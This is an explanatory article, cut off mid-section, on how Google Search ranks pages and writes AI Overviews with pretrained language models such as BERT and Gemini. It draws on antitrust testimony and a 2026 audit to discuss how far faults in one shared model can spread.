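# Search engines built on language models, and the safety of many products sharing one pretrained model

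## How search engines and pretrained language models work

A search engine is a computer system that finds documents relevant to a user's request and ranks them. For most of their history, web search engines did this by matching words and counting links. Since 2019 Google Search, the largest of them, has also used BERT, a neural network that Google trained on a large body of general text and then adapted to evaluate pages. Since 2024 it has used Gemini, a family of much larger models, to write answers above the list of results. BERT and Gemini are pretrained language models. Because such models are expensive to make but inexpensive to adapt, a handful of them are now used in search engines, chat assistants, office software and the products of companies that never trained their own. A fault in one model can therefore appear in many products at once. How often that happens, and whether it makes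 wide sharing itself a safety problem, depends a good deal on exactly what the products share.

### From query to results page

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and download the pages they find. Google then analyses the pages and stores the results in an index. Only indexed pages can appear in search results, and Google warns website owners in its guide that not every page reaches the index. Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, testified in October 2023 in the US government's antitrust case against the company that the web holds trillions of pages, many of them spam, and that Google indexes hundreds of billions (transcript in The Capitol Forum, 2023).

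Nayak compared the index, which lists the pages on which each word occurs, to the one at the back of a book. Engineers call this an inverted index. An exhibit from the same case, posted by the US Department of Justice, shows one for three short texts. Text 1 is about a bright blue butterfly, text 2 about forgetting "the great sky", and text 3 about searching "the bright blue sky". The entry for "blue" lists texts 1 and 3, and an entry for "sky" would list 2 and 3. Given the query "blue sky", the engine compares the two lists and returns text 3, the only text on both. The method still works on hundreds of billions of pages because the engine doesn't have to read through the texts themselves.

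An ordinary query may match millions of web pages, far too many to examine in a fraction of a second. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a trade-press digest of the testimony, quotes Nayak's explanation of how Google narrows them down. In this step, called retrieval, Google sorts each list so that pages of likely high quality come early, and it stops once it has tens of thousands of candidates.

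Next the engine scores the candidates using measurements called ranking signals. These include the words on the page and whether they appear in the title or the body, links from other pages, the user's location, how often earlier users clicked on the page for the same query, and how fresh the page is, which matters more for news about a sports team than for a turkey recipe. Google still lists PageRank, its original formula for weighing links, among its core ranking systems. Google engineer Pandu Nayak's counts range from "maybe over a hundred" signals to several hundred, presumably depending on what one counts as a single signal. According to notes in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google's traditional scoring was in the style of BM25, a standard formula from the 1990s. Under BM25, containing a query word raises a page's score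 more if the word is rare across the whole collection, and each repetition of the word adds less than the one before.

A fast scoring step cuts the tens of thousands of candidates to several hundred, and a step that uses more computation puts those in order. The models that need the most computation score even fewer pages. RankBrain, a neural network that Google added in 2015, adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 pages, because running it on hundreds would take too much computation. Academic systems often use similar stages, and *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) calls the late step reranking. A reranking model can move a good page from twentieth place to first, but it can't recover a page that an earlier stage removed.

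The user then sees a results page of about ten links, each with a title and a snippet of text, plus extras that suit the query. A search for "bicycle repair shops" will probably bring up local businesses, while "modern bicycle" is more likely to bring up pictures. Sometimes Google puts a featured snippet at the top, which is a passage copied from one of the pages because it seems to answer the question directly.

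### Where word matching fails

In the early days of Google Search, a query for "pziza" found only pages with the same misspelling, according to Google's *How AI powers great search results*. Similarly, a query about dolphins that is matched word for word misses a page about porpoises unless the page also contains the word "dolphin". Spelling correction and lists of related words solve much of this problem.

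Word order is harder for a search engine to handle. *Understanding searches better than ever before*, the October 2019 post that announced Google's use of BERT in search, gives the example "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", typed by a Brazilian who wants to visit the United States. The word "to" shows the direction of travel, but it is so common that a formula that rewards rare words gives it almost no weight. Even if the formula did count it, the engine would still treat the query as an unordered collection of words, which computer scientists call a bag of words. An American planning a trip to Brazil could type the same words with "brazil" and "usa" swapped, and the bag would be identical. In court, Nayak gave the example of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which such a system cannot distinguish.

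For a search about a Brazilian travelling to the US, Google's older system returned results about US citizens travelling to Brazil. With BERT, the first results were links on how a Brazilian gets a US visa, according to Engadget's *Google now understands more conversational search queries* (2019). In another of the post's examples, the old system matched "stand" in the query "do estheticians stand a lot at work" with "stand-alone".

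Google chose these examples to present a launch, so they show a type of error that the new model could correct, but not how often it did. Google also published a failure. When asked what state is south of Nebraska, the system with BERT still offered a community called "South Nebraska".

### What BERT is

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a piece of text. Word2vec, a method from 2013, produces an embedding for every word by processing a large body of text and recording which words tend to occur near each other. Each list of perhaps 128 numbers can be pictured as a point in a space with 128 dimensions. On the slide that Nayak showed the court, "porpoise" was right beside "dolphin", a little further from "SeaWorld" and far from "Paris". Computers commonly measure closeness with the dot product,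 which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high total indicates related meanings.

Word2vec gives each word a single embedding, whatever sentence the word is in. In "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired", "it" refers to the animal. If "tired" is changed to "too wide", "it" refers to the road, so no fixed list of numbers for "it" can be right in both sentences. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, instead recomputes each word's embedding from the words around it. The network learns how much weight to give each of those words, a mechanism known as attention. In the first sentence, "tired" would get a large weight, and the embedding of "it" would move towards that of "animal".

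BERT is a stack of such layers, 12 in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it mainly on a fill-in-the-blank exercise. They chose 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in each passage at random and had the network predict them from the context on both sides. Given "my dog is hairy" with the last word hidden, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary of 30,000, and training adjusts the network to give "hairy" a higher probability. The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label anything. Researchers call this self-supervision. Since real text has no blanks, the team hid the chosen token only 80% of the time, replaced it with a random one 10% of the time and left it unchanged the other 10%. In a second exercise, the network had to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

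Earlier language models mostly read from left to right and predicted the next word. Devlin and colleagues tested whether context on both sides mattered by training a left-to-right version of the same network on the same text. When both versions were trained without the passage-matching exercise, the two-sided model scored 87.9 on a test of finding answers in a passage, and the left-to-right model scored 77.8. In the visa query, the two-sided network can use both "brazil traveler" before "to" and "usa" after it.

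The smaller BERT model has 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the larger has 340 million. Both were trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. By 2021 Google had developed MUM, a language model for search that, according to Nayak, has a thousand times as many parameters as BERT.

### Train once, adapt many times

The training described so far, called pretraining, produces a model that fills in blanks, which has little direct use. To adapt the model to a particular task, an engineer fine-tunes it by adding a small output layer and training the whole network a little further on examples of that task. For search ranking, each example pairs a query and a page with evidence of whether the page was relevant, such as a human rater's judgement. Fine-tuning changes all the parameters, so each task ends up with its own copy of the model,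 although all the copies started from the same pretrained parameters.

Pretraining the larger BERT took four days on 64 of Google's specialised chips, but starting from the finished model, any of the paper's results could be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a rented unit of the same hardware. Fine-tuning also needs far fewer labelled examples than training from nothing, because the model has already learned a good deal about language. In one of the paper's tests, which has only 2,500 training examples, the model must judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. The larger BERT got 70.1% right, against 61.7% for the best system before pretrained transformers.

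Google also released the pretrained model for free. Lin and colleagues credit that decision, together with the small amount of computation fine-tuning needs, for BERT's rapid spread. The first paper to use BERT for ranking appeared about three months after BERT itself. Engineers call the model before adaptation the base model. They describe the model and its maker as upstream, and the products others build on it as downstream.

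A fine-tuned BERT can rank pages as a cross-encoder or as a dual encoder. A cross-encoder reads the query and the page together as one text and outputs a score. Every word of the query can affect how the network represents every word of the page, which usually makes the score more accurate. But the network has to run again for each pair of query and page, so this method suits the last few dozen candidates. A dual encoder turns the query and the page into separate embeddings and compares them with a dot product. The engine can compute the page embeddings in advance, which makes this method fast enough for retrieval. It can also find pages that share no words with the query.

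### Models that score text and models that write it

BERT is an encoder, which takes in text and outputs embeddings or a score. Gemini is a generator, which writes text. A generator computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the later words do not exist yet, it uses the context to the left, while BERT uses the context on both sides. Makers of large generators fine-tune them too, typically to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and often call this post-training. In search, they also give the generator retrieved pages to base its answer on, which is called grounding.

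An encoder that makes a mistake ranks a page too high or too low, and readers who never see the right page have no sign that anything went wrong. A generator's mistakes reach the reader as false sentences, which are usually fluent.

Some models, such as MUM, can both analyse and produce language. Google used MUM for particular features but not for general ranking. People in the industry also use "large language model" for both encoders and generators. Notes of a conversation with another Google engineer, also a US Department of Justice exhibit, describe one of the company's ranking components as "an LLM system that uses BERT". Most people today associate the term with chatbots. A statement that Google Search "runs on a large language model" could therefore refer to the ordering of the links, the paragraph above them, or both.

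The broader term "foundation model" came from a Stanford University report with more than a hundred contributors. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The report's first examples include BERT and a product that depends on it, Google Search.

Bommasani and colleagues chose the term "foundation model" because they found the existing terms inadequate. "Pretrained model" described the technique but missed the change in practice, in which a whole field had begun to build on a few shared models. "Language model" was too narrow, since the same approach works for images and even protein sequences. "General-purpose model" suggested something finished, whereas these models need adapting before they do a job well. "Foundation" was meant to convey that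 incompleteness, and also that anything built on a bad foundation is at risk, which leads to their argument about defects that every adapted model inherits. They were careful not to imply that the foundations were good, and wrote in 2021 that nobody understood the models well enough to say whether they could be trusted.

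## What it means for search ranking to depend on a language model

A claim that Google Search depends on a language model can mean that the engine uses one somewhere, that its results would get worse without it, or that it couldn't rank pages at all without it. Google's announcements confirm that it uses one. Evidence from court makes it very likely that results would also get worse without it, mainly for long and unusual queries, although outsiders can't say by how much. The claim that Google couldn't rank pages at all without a language model is much harder to defend, because the company ranked them for about two decades before it had BERT.

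How much a search ranking depends on a language model affects how far a fault in the model can spread. When the model supplies one signal among a hundred, a fault may move a page down a place or two or have no visible effect, but if the model alone determines the order, the same fault can reach every results page.

Most of the public detail comes from the antitrust case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023) covers the morning of Pandu Nayak's testimony, when Google's lawyers asked him about the history of the company's ranking models. The same court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) covers the afternoon, when a Justice Department lawyer questioned him about Google's internal slides. Nayak was a defence witness, and Google had some reason to credit its ranking to its engineers' skill rather than to the user data it had gathered.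 The slides are harder to discount because Google's staff wrote them for each other.

### From RankBrain to MUM

For years Google's search team deliberately avoided machine learning. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the team held a "deeply philosophical position" that it should understand in detail how its systems worked. Engineers therefore wrote the ranking functions by hand. When something went wrong, they could look for the part that had caused it and fix it.

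In 2015, Google introduced RankBrain, which adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 pages. RankBrain can apply what it learned from one query to another. If the training data show that a page answers a certain query, RankBrain also gives the page a good score when a user replaces one word of the query with a synonym, because the two queries have similar embeddings. In an example from Google, it connects "the consumer at the highest level of a food chain" with the phrase "apex predator". But RankBrain is not a language model like BERT, because it treats text as a bag of words and Google trains it on searches and clicks.

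Neural matching followed in 2018 and works much earlier in the search process, at retrieval. It compares the whole query with whole pages. The query "insights how to manage a green" makes little sense word by word. According to Google, neural matching connects this query with management tips based on a personality guide that sorts people by colour.

Google introduced BERT to its search engine in October 2019, saying it would help with one in ten US searches in English and that a BERT model was also improving featured snippets in two dozen countries. In December the company extended BERT to more than 70 languages. The share of queries stayed at about 10%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google BERT International Launch Still Impacts ~10% Of Queries* (2019), which cites Google's spokesman Danny Sullivan. In October 2020 Google (2020) announced that BERT was "now used in almost every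 query in English", which Search Engine Land (2020) reported as a rise from 10%.

The two figures probably measure slightly different things. The 2019 figure counts searches that Google said BERT would help it understand better, while the 2020 figure counts searches in which Google used BERT. A model can score the pages for a query without changing their order, so the 2020 announcement shows that Google used BERT for nearly all English searches, but not how many results pages it changed. In the same announcement, Google introduced another neural network, for spelling, and said that a new way of judging single passages within a page would improve 7% of queries across all languages.

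DeepRank is Google's internal name for BERT when it is used for ranking, as Nayak confirmed to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The same example appears under both names. For the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", the older system returns a page about filling prescriptions, while DeepRank finds a page on whether a friend or relative may collect them. DeepRank works late in the process, after other signals have cut the candidates to several hundred. A 2019 slide headed "Serving DeepRank at the top" suggests that it scores only the best of those, but the exact number isn't public.

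RankEmbed is another internal name, for a system that does what Google's public posts attribute to neural matching. The two may well be the same. Google launched RankEmbed without BERT and later added BERT to make RankEmbedBERT. Ordinary index lookup still finds most of the candidates, and RankEmbed adds a few more, "for some definition of few", as Nayak put it.

MUM, from 2021, is so large that Google doesn't run it on live searches. Engineers use it to train smaller models for particular jobs, and those models run instead. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that MUM contributed to about 90 launches in a single year. One was a classifier that detects searches by people who may be suicidal, so that Google can show a helpline. With MUM's help, it detected twice as many of these searches in seven languages.

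Google has said publicly that MUM plays no part in general ranking, but Nayak testified that the company had used MUM to improve RankEmbed, which helps rank results. Both statements can be true if MUM only helped to train RankEmbed and never scored pages itself. In that case, a fault in MUM could still affect the order of results through the smaller RankEmbed model.

| System | In use since | Its job | Pages it runs on |
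|---|---|---|---|
| RankBrain | 2015 | Adjusts scores near the end of ranking | The top 20 or 30 |
| Neural matching | 2018 | Helps with retrieval | Number not public |
| DeepRank (BERT) | 2019 | Scores pages late in ranking | Some part of the last several hundred |
| RankEmbed, later RankEmbedBERT | Between 2015 and 2019; BERT came later | Adds candidates and supplies a ranking signal | Searches stored page embeddings and adds "a few" pages |
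| MUM | 2021 | Trains smaller models | None directly |

### How retraining can reorder unchanged pages

RankEmbed is a dual encoder, according to notes of a January 2025 call with Nayak that the US Department of Justice posted as an exhibit. It scores a page by the dot product of the query's embedding and the page's. Real embeddings have a hundred or more numbers, but this example uses two. The query is (0.8, 0.6), page A is (0.6, 0.8) and page B is (1, 0).

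- Page A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Page B: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

Page A ranks first. Google regularly retrains such models to keep them up to date with new events. Suppose engineers retrain the half of the network that handles queries, and the same query now maps to (1, 0).

- Page A: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60
- Page B: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.00

Page B now leads. The user typed the same words, and neither page changed.

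Each of these embeddings can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings depends only on the angle between their arrows. The query began about 16 degrees from page A and 37 degrees from page B, and retraining turned it to point the same way as B. If retraining had turned the pages by the same angle as the query, the scores would not have changed. Because the scores depend on how the query and pages are positioned relative to each other, engineers can't normally compare a query embedding from a new version of a model with page embeddings from an old one. If they retrain both halves, they have to recompute every stored page embedding.

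In a full search engine, other signals can keep such a change from reordering the results. Suppose the final score adds a second signal, such as page quality, on which page A scores 0.5 higher than page B. A's total lead is then 0.66 before retraining and 0.10 afterwards, so A stays in first place. An engine that ranked by the embeddings alone would have swapped the two pages.

A cross-encoder stores no page embeddings, so a retrained version takes effect at the next search without engineers having to recompute anything. But no one can split its single score into a part from the query and a part from the page. If page A's score falls from 0.91 to 0.85 after retraining, engineers can see the drop but have no separate query and page embeddings to check for changes.

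Nayak described DeepRank to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia only as a transformer model that processes sequences and costs more to train than RankBrain. Its expense and its late position in the ranking process would fit a cross-encoder.

### Why Google kept its hand-made signals

Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked Nayak how the models fit together and whether one replaces another. Nayak answered that "we don't turn over the ranking as a whole to these large models". Google keeps a set of ranking functions that its engineers understand, and feeds the models' outputs into them as "additional signals". The functions weigh the models' outputs against each other and against older signals such as page quality. Nayak said this preserved "a modicum of control".

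A 2019 slide produced by the government's lawyer is consistent with this account. According to the slide, Google is not turning ranking entirely over to deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, because deep learning is "still a black box". The slide also mentions "various protections to limit model". Asked about it in 2023, Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it would be "risky" for Google or anyone else to let such systems make the whole decision, and that doing so would make ranking "very hard to control".

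DeepRank is a black box even to Nayak, Google's head of search quality. When the lawyer asked whether it had learned only about language or also about the world, Nayak was confident that it had learned something about both, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to give a "crisp statement". He could say that the model worked, and roughly why, but not exactly what it had learned.

Google's engineers instead hand-craft almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix", according to notes of a conversation with another engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim (U.S. Department of Justice, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*, 2025). They often start with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns a raw measurement into a score between 0 and 1. Its formula is 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where x is the measurement, m is the midpoint (the measurement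 that scores 0.5) and k is the curve's steepness.

Suppose k is 1 and m is 5. A page that measures 7 scores about 0.88, and a page that measures 3 scores about 0.12. If the signal favours too many weak pages, an engineer can move the midpoint to 7, and the page that measures 7 drops to 0.5. The engineer has changed one number and can predict the effect on every page. With BERT, nobody knows which of the millions of parameters to change to correct a particular bad result.

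According to Kim's notes, engineers set most "hand-crafted" signals by using regression to fit the curve to page content, clicks and human ratings. They pick the midpoint manually only in extreme cases. Like the signals Kim lists as exceptions, these signals learn from data, but they are simple enough for people to read. Kim's list of exceptions looks incomplete because it leaves out RankEmbed, which is one of Google's main signals trained with a language model, according to the US Department of Justice's notes of the call with Nayak.

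Those notes show how engineers use this readability. Nayak typed a query into Google with an internal debugging window open. The window showed a table of the ten links on the results page, with each link's score on every top-level signal and its total score. An engineer who thinks the second link should be first can compare the two links signal by signal. Each signal also affects the total in only one direction, so a higher value on a signal that favours a page never lowers that page's total.

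Such tools matter most when a bad result causes a scandal. According to reports that Nayak mentioned on the call, Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" was once a page by a Holocaust denier. Google then changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first. The notes don't describe the change, but a company would understandably want to know which signal had put that page at the top.

Google has also tried to make the language models themselves easier to understand. Kim's notes describe eDeepRank, which uses BERT and tries to split the model's signals into components that engineers can inspect. Nayak reported some success with the same idea. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled its traditional signals, and that combining these predicted signals with the real ones improved results. An engineer could then learn, for example, that DeepRank favours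 a page because it predicts high quality, while the hand-made quality signal is low. This would help the engineer decide where to look, but it wouldn't explain why the network made that prediction. Kim didn't know the details of eDeepRank, so the notes are weak evidence of how well it works.

The argument that many signals keep each other in check is weaker when the signals fail for the same reasons. DeepRank and RankEmbedBERT both use BERT, and both learn partly from Google's records of searches and clicks. If BERT misreads a certain kind of phrase, the two signals could be wrong about the same page, and each would appear to confirm the other. The hand-made signals would then have to outweigh both.

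### What the results would lose

The direct way to find out how much a search engine depends on a component is to remove it and measure the results. Google is well equipped to do this. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the company has about 16,000 human raters, who rate the results for fixed sets of perhaps 15,000 queries. Google turns their ratings into what it calls an IS score. When an engineer changes the ranking, most of the results already have ratings, so Google can compute a new score quickly. It ran more than 600,000 experiments of this type in one year.

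Navboost, one of Google's older systems, is a large table that records which results users clicked for which queries. In 2017 Google tested cutting its data from 18 months to 13 and found no meaningful change in search quality. A similar test with BERT switched off would show how much search quality depends on BERT, but the best public evidence is Nayak's ranking of past launches. He called RankBrain the biggest single improvement to search that he could remember, and DeepRank the biggest since RankBrain.

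The improvement measured when a model launches may be a poor guide to how much worse search would get if the model were removed years later. Since launching BERT, Google has used it to retrain some of its older retrieval systems. Removing BERT completely would mean undoing those improvements too, so the loss could be larger than the original gain. It could also be smaller, if newer models have learned to do what BERT does.

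The raters' scores are also an imperfect guide to what users want. An internal Google presentation about BERT warned that "performance that rocks metrics may not impress users", because a rater spends a few minutes on a topic that the user may have known for years. Nayak accepted this point for individual users, but said that people on the whole search more when IS scores rise.

The loss would certainly be uneven across queries. About 15% of the searches Google receives each day are ones it has never seen before. Navboost has no recorded clicks for a new query, so the engine has to rely more on the words themselves, and a model that handles language well should help most there. Nayak made the same point about RankEmbedBERT and MUM. Before MUM, a user who asked "can worms have seizures" got a passage about whether worms cause seizures in people. With MUM's help, Google found one about seizures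 in roundworms. Someone who types the name of a bank would probably notice no difference if Google switched all these models off.

The evidence conflicts on how well RankEmbed handles rare queries. In 2023 Nayak testified that it retrieves "some really great documents", particularly for long-tail queries, the many queries that few people ever type. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on that testimony in its remedies decision, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), and found that RankEmbed had "particularly helped" with such queries. But according to notes of the January 2025 call, also with Nayak, RankEmbed is of high quality on common queries and "can perform poorly for tail queries".

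The most likely explanation is that the two statements are about different uses. In 2023 Nayak was describing what RankEmbedBERT adds to an engine that already looks up words in an index. In that role, it only has to find a few good pages that the index missed, and other signals can rank its bad suggestions lower. In 2025 he may have been describing RankEmbed by itself, with nothing to correct its mistakes. The version with BERT may also simply be better than the one without it.

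FastSearch gives some support to this explanation. Google built it on RankEmbed's signals to supply pages to its Gemini models quickly, and the court found its results worse than those of the full search engine. But the court attributed FastSearch's speed to retrieving fewer pages, so the embeddings may not account for all of the difference in quality. If this explanation is right, Google's language models help most with rare queries, though relying on one of them alone is also riskiest for those queries.

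The experience of Microsoft's Bing suggests that language models are only part of what makes a search engine good. By December 2019 Bing was using BERT on all its queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable, while Google still used it on a tenth. Yet Nayak testified that Google had usually scored three or four IS points higher when the two were compared. Google designed that test and employed the raters, so it isn't a neutral measure. Click data is an obvious candidate to explain Google's lead. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that 13 months of Google's click data equal more than 17 years of Bing's.

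Kim's other explanation was that Microsoft found its ranking harder to repair because it relied on complex machine-learned functions. This is a competitor's opinion, and Nayak admitted in court that he could only "hazard a guess" about the details of how Bing works. The court found that Microsoft has more recently licensed some models from OpenAI for Bing and its assistant Copilot, and fine-tunes them when it needs to. Microsoft also uses other models. Some of these models write summaries above Bing's links, so the licences alone don't show how much the order of the links depends on OpenAI.

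### Whether Google could rank pages without one

A search engine can rank the web without a pretrained language model. Google did so until 2019, and it used no deep learning in search until 2015. When Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked how important Navboost was compared with other signals, Nayak said that some components "you can't really turn off", and gave the index as an example. He said he didn't know what turning it off would even mean, since the words on the page were in some ways "the most important thing". DeepRank would have almost nothing to score without the index. If Google removed BERT, it would still have its index, links, click records and page-quality scores.

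In a 2021 post about MUM, Nayak wrote that none of Google's hundreds of algorithms and models was "wholly reliant on any singular large model". He said in court two years later that this was still true. This could be true of each component even if many of them rely partly on the same large model.

The old engine also might not work as well today as it did in 2018, because the web has changed. Kim had started Google's page-quality team about 17 years earlier, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of pages for search engines to find. People still complain about quality, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, and "AI makes it worse". A system that mostly matches words and counts links would now have to rank far more text that people or programs had written to score well on it.

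Some of Google's reasons for limiting the models have also weakened. The 2019 slide said that DeepRank would not replace RankBrain because the two had "complementary strengths". RankBrain had learned from a huge number of searches what people want when they type unusual queries, while DeepRank was better at language. An internal newsletter explained that DeepRank could learn the common sense that raters use, but at the time had nowhere near the capacity to store all the world knowledge that users' preferences reflect. By 2023 Nayak thought the two systems were "becoming less complementary", since "DeepRank is taking on more and more of that capability now". He also pointed out that companies were by then training the same type of network on web text to give chatbots this kind of knowledge.

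MUM was too slow to use on live searches, but this limit can also ease. As hardware and training methods improve, engineers can run larger models on more pages in the same fraction of a second. Greater speed doesn't make a network easier to understand, so the problem of control remains.

By January 2025 Google's engineers were "re-thinking their search stack from the ground-up", with a more prominent role for large language models, according to the US Department of Justice's notes of the call with Nayak. The notes list retrieval, ranking and the display of results as parts that Google might redesign, and computation time as a constraint. Such a redesign is hard to reconcile with the caution of the 2019 slide, unless Google has found a way to keep the new models as readable as its old signals or has decided that it needs readability less.

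Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the redesign has gone. Google's public guide to its ranking systems, in a copy from August 2026, reads much as it would have before the rethinking began, and still lists neural matching as a system in use. But the guide lists systems by name, and Google can change a system without renaming it, as it did when it added BERT to RankEmbed.

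## Search answers written by a general-purpose model

Google ranks pages by a score that combines a language model's output with links, clicks, page quality and many other signals. When a model writes the answer instead, every word comes from the model, so click records and quality scores can't outweigh a mistake such as a wrong date. Engineers also have no table of signals showing where the date came from.

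When a search engine puts a bad page at the top of its results, the reader can usually see who published it, but a model that writes answers can produce a sentence that nobody has ever published.

Google could do without the written answer more easily than it could do without ranking. A results page without the summary would still have its links, and Google showed no summary for most of the searches in a large 2026 audit. A fault in the writing model can ruin the answer without affecting the links, but this protects only users who read past the answer.

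### How Google makes an AI Overview

An AI Overview is a summary that Google places above some search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reproduces one about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams pick new players. The overview gives the draft's dates (23–25 April), its city (Pittsburgh), the starting time of each round and the channels showing it.

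Google's systems first decide whether to show such an answer. In its 2025 remedies decision, the US District Court for the District of Columbia cited testimony by Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, that an overview appears when Google thinks it is "high quality information and a net add to the page". Whether Google shows one depends partly on signals from the search results. Google has also said that it holds overviews back on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but it doesn't publish the criteria.

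A Gemini model's training data has a cutoff date, and retraining takes weeks or months, so the model can't be relied on for this year's television schedule. Google therefore retrieves pages for the model to base its answers on. This helps with invented facts as well as outdated ones, because a model is fairly accurate on common facts but unreliable on obscure ones.

The model then writes the answer one token at a time. When its input includes several pages about the draft, "23" becomes far more likely than any other number to follow "April". But what the model learned in pretraining still affects the probabilities, so it can write a sentence that none of the pages contains. Finally, the overview links to the pages offered as evidence, and Google intends the design to let readers trace each claim to one of them.

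According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google's search team takes a Gemini base model and post-trains it for search, so the model that writes search answers isn't simply the Gemini app placed inside Search. The court said Google uses one of the resulting models, MAGIT, to get answers in the format that AI Overviews need. Google trains MAGIT on "Search data", though the government never established what kind of data or how much. Google doesn't pretrain its base Gemini models on users' queries and clicks. It considered doing so but decided that the benefit didn't justify it. The model's knowledge of the world therefore comes mostly from general text, and a later, much narrower stage of training teaches it how to answer searches.

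The court found that Google grounds its "Gemini models" in general with FastSearch, a quick but lower-quality search that relies on RankEmbed's signals. Google also builds FastSearch into Vertex AI, a cloud service that other companies can use to ground their own products in Google's results. The Gemini app gets its web results through Vertex too. The court didn't state whether AI Overviews use FastSearch, full search or a mixture. One expert witness described an overview as a summary of "the search results that come back", which sounds more like full search.

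Full search relies partly on BERT and FastSearch relies on RankEmbed, so in either case one language model helps choose the pages another one uses. The choice between them still matters, because full search has many other signals that can correct a bad suggestion. If the retrieval model misses the one page that answers the question, Gemini writes its answer from the pages it did get, and that answer can be just as fluent, whereas a person looking at ten poor links would probably notice that something was missing.

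Google presumably accepts FastSearch's lower quality because of its speed. The exact order of the retrieved pages may also matter less when a model reads all of them than when a person clicks only the first.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2026

Google launched AI Overviews in 2024. By June 2026 they had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. This figure isn't directly comparable with a chatbot's audience, because people choose to open a chatbot, while an overview appears when they search. Some users may not realise that a model wrote it.

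AI Mode, which Google added to Search in 2025, is closer to a chatbot and lets users go deeper into a topic. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it had more than a billion monthly users. Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that by October, queries in AI Mode were about three times as long as traditional searches.

The boundaries between these products are disappearing. Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in July that the company had recently combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience". After the next earnings call, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) described traditional Search as merging with them too. In October, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google also plans to add agents, systems that carry out tasks for the user, to Search.

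Each of these steps makes search depend more on the writing model. In a merged product, a user who wants to know more after reading an overview can ask a follow-up question instead of clicking a link, which was previously the natural next step, and the model writes that answer too.

Google calls the model behind the overviews a custom version of Gemini, and Gemini changes quickly. In July Pichai announced Gemini 3.6 Flash and said that pretraining for Gemini 4 had begun, but he didn't link either model to the overviews. A new base model can change the facts in an answer even if no page on the web has changed, just as a retrained ranking model can reorder unchanged pages.

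### How often overviews appear, and what they cite

Xu and colleagues carried out the broadest independent check so far. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, their program searched for 55,393 queries from Google's public lists of trending US searches. It entered each query into Google in a fresh browser in Northern Virginia, so earlier searches couldn't influence the results.

An overview appeared for 7,583 of the queries, or 13.7%. Questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. The rate was 84.3% for questions beginning with "how" and 47.9% for those beginning with "who". Longer queries also produced overviews more often, even when they weren't questions.

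The rate also varied by topic. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of queries on politics and 9.6% on law and government, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive subjects. But they appeared for 26.6% of health queries, about twice the average.

The 13.7% figure applies to the trending queries in the sample, not to all Google searches. Trending queries are often names of teams or celebrities, and half the sample was about sport. Someone who types full questions will see overviews most of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that such people tend to know less about the topic. If so, the users who see the most overviews are also the least able to spot mistakes in them.

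An overview typically cited eight pages. The cited sites were more credible on average than the links on the first page of results, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 where Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. Social media accounts for much of the difference. About half of the first-page links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations.

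The overviews' advantage disappears at the top of the page, where people are most likely to click. The first link averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the overview of the same query, and the top three links also scored slightly higher than the overview. The scale rates only some websites, covering 60% of the citations and 49% of the first-page links. Overviews seem to cite sources about as good as the best few links and much better than the rest.

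However, Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in overviews didn't appear on the first page of results for the same query. If anything, those sites were slightly more credible than the others. Google says that overviews rest on "top web results", which could still be true if "top" includes results beyond the first page. But the finding shows that Google chooses pages for the model differently from how it chooses links for people.

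The answers are also unstable. When a query trended on several days and produced an overview each time, the text was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons between consecutive appearances. On average, only about 16% of the links cited in either overview were cited in both. Some of this change is appropriate because news changes from day to day, but it makes errors hard to report, since the incorrect sentence may be gone by the time anyone at Google looks for it.

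### How many claims the cited pages support

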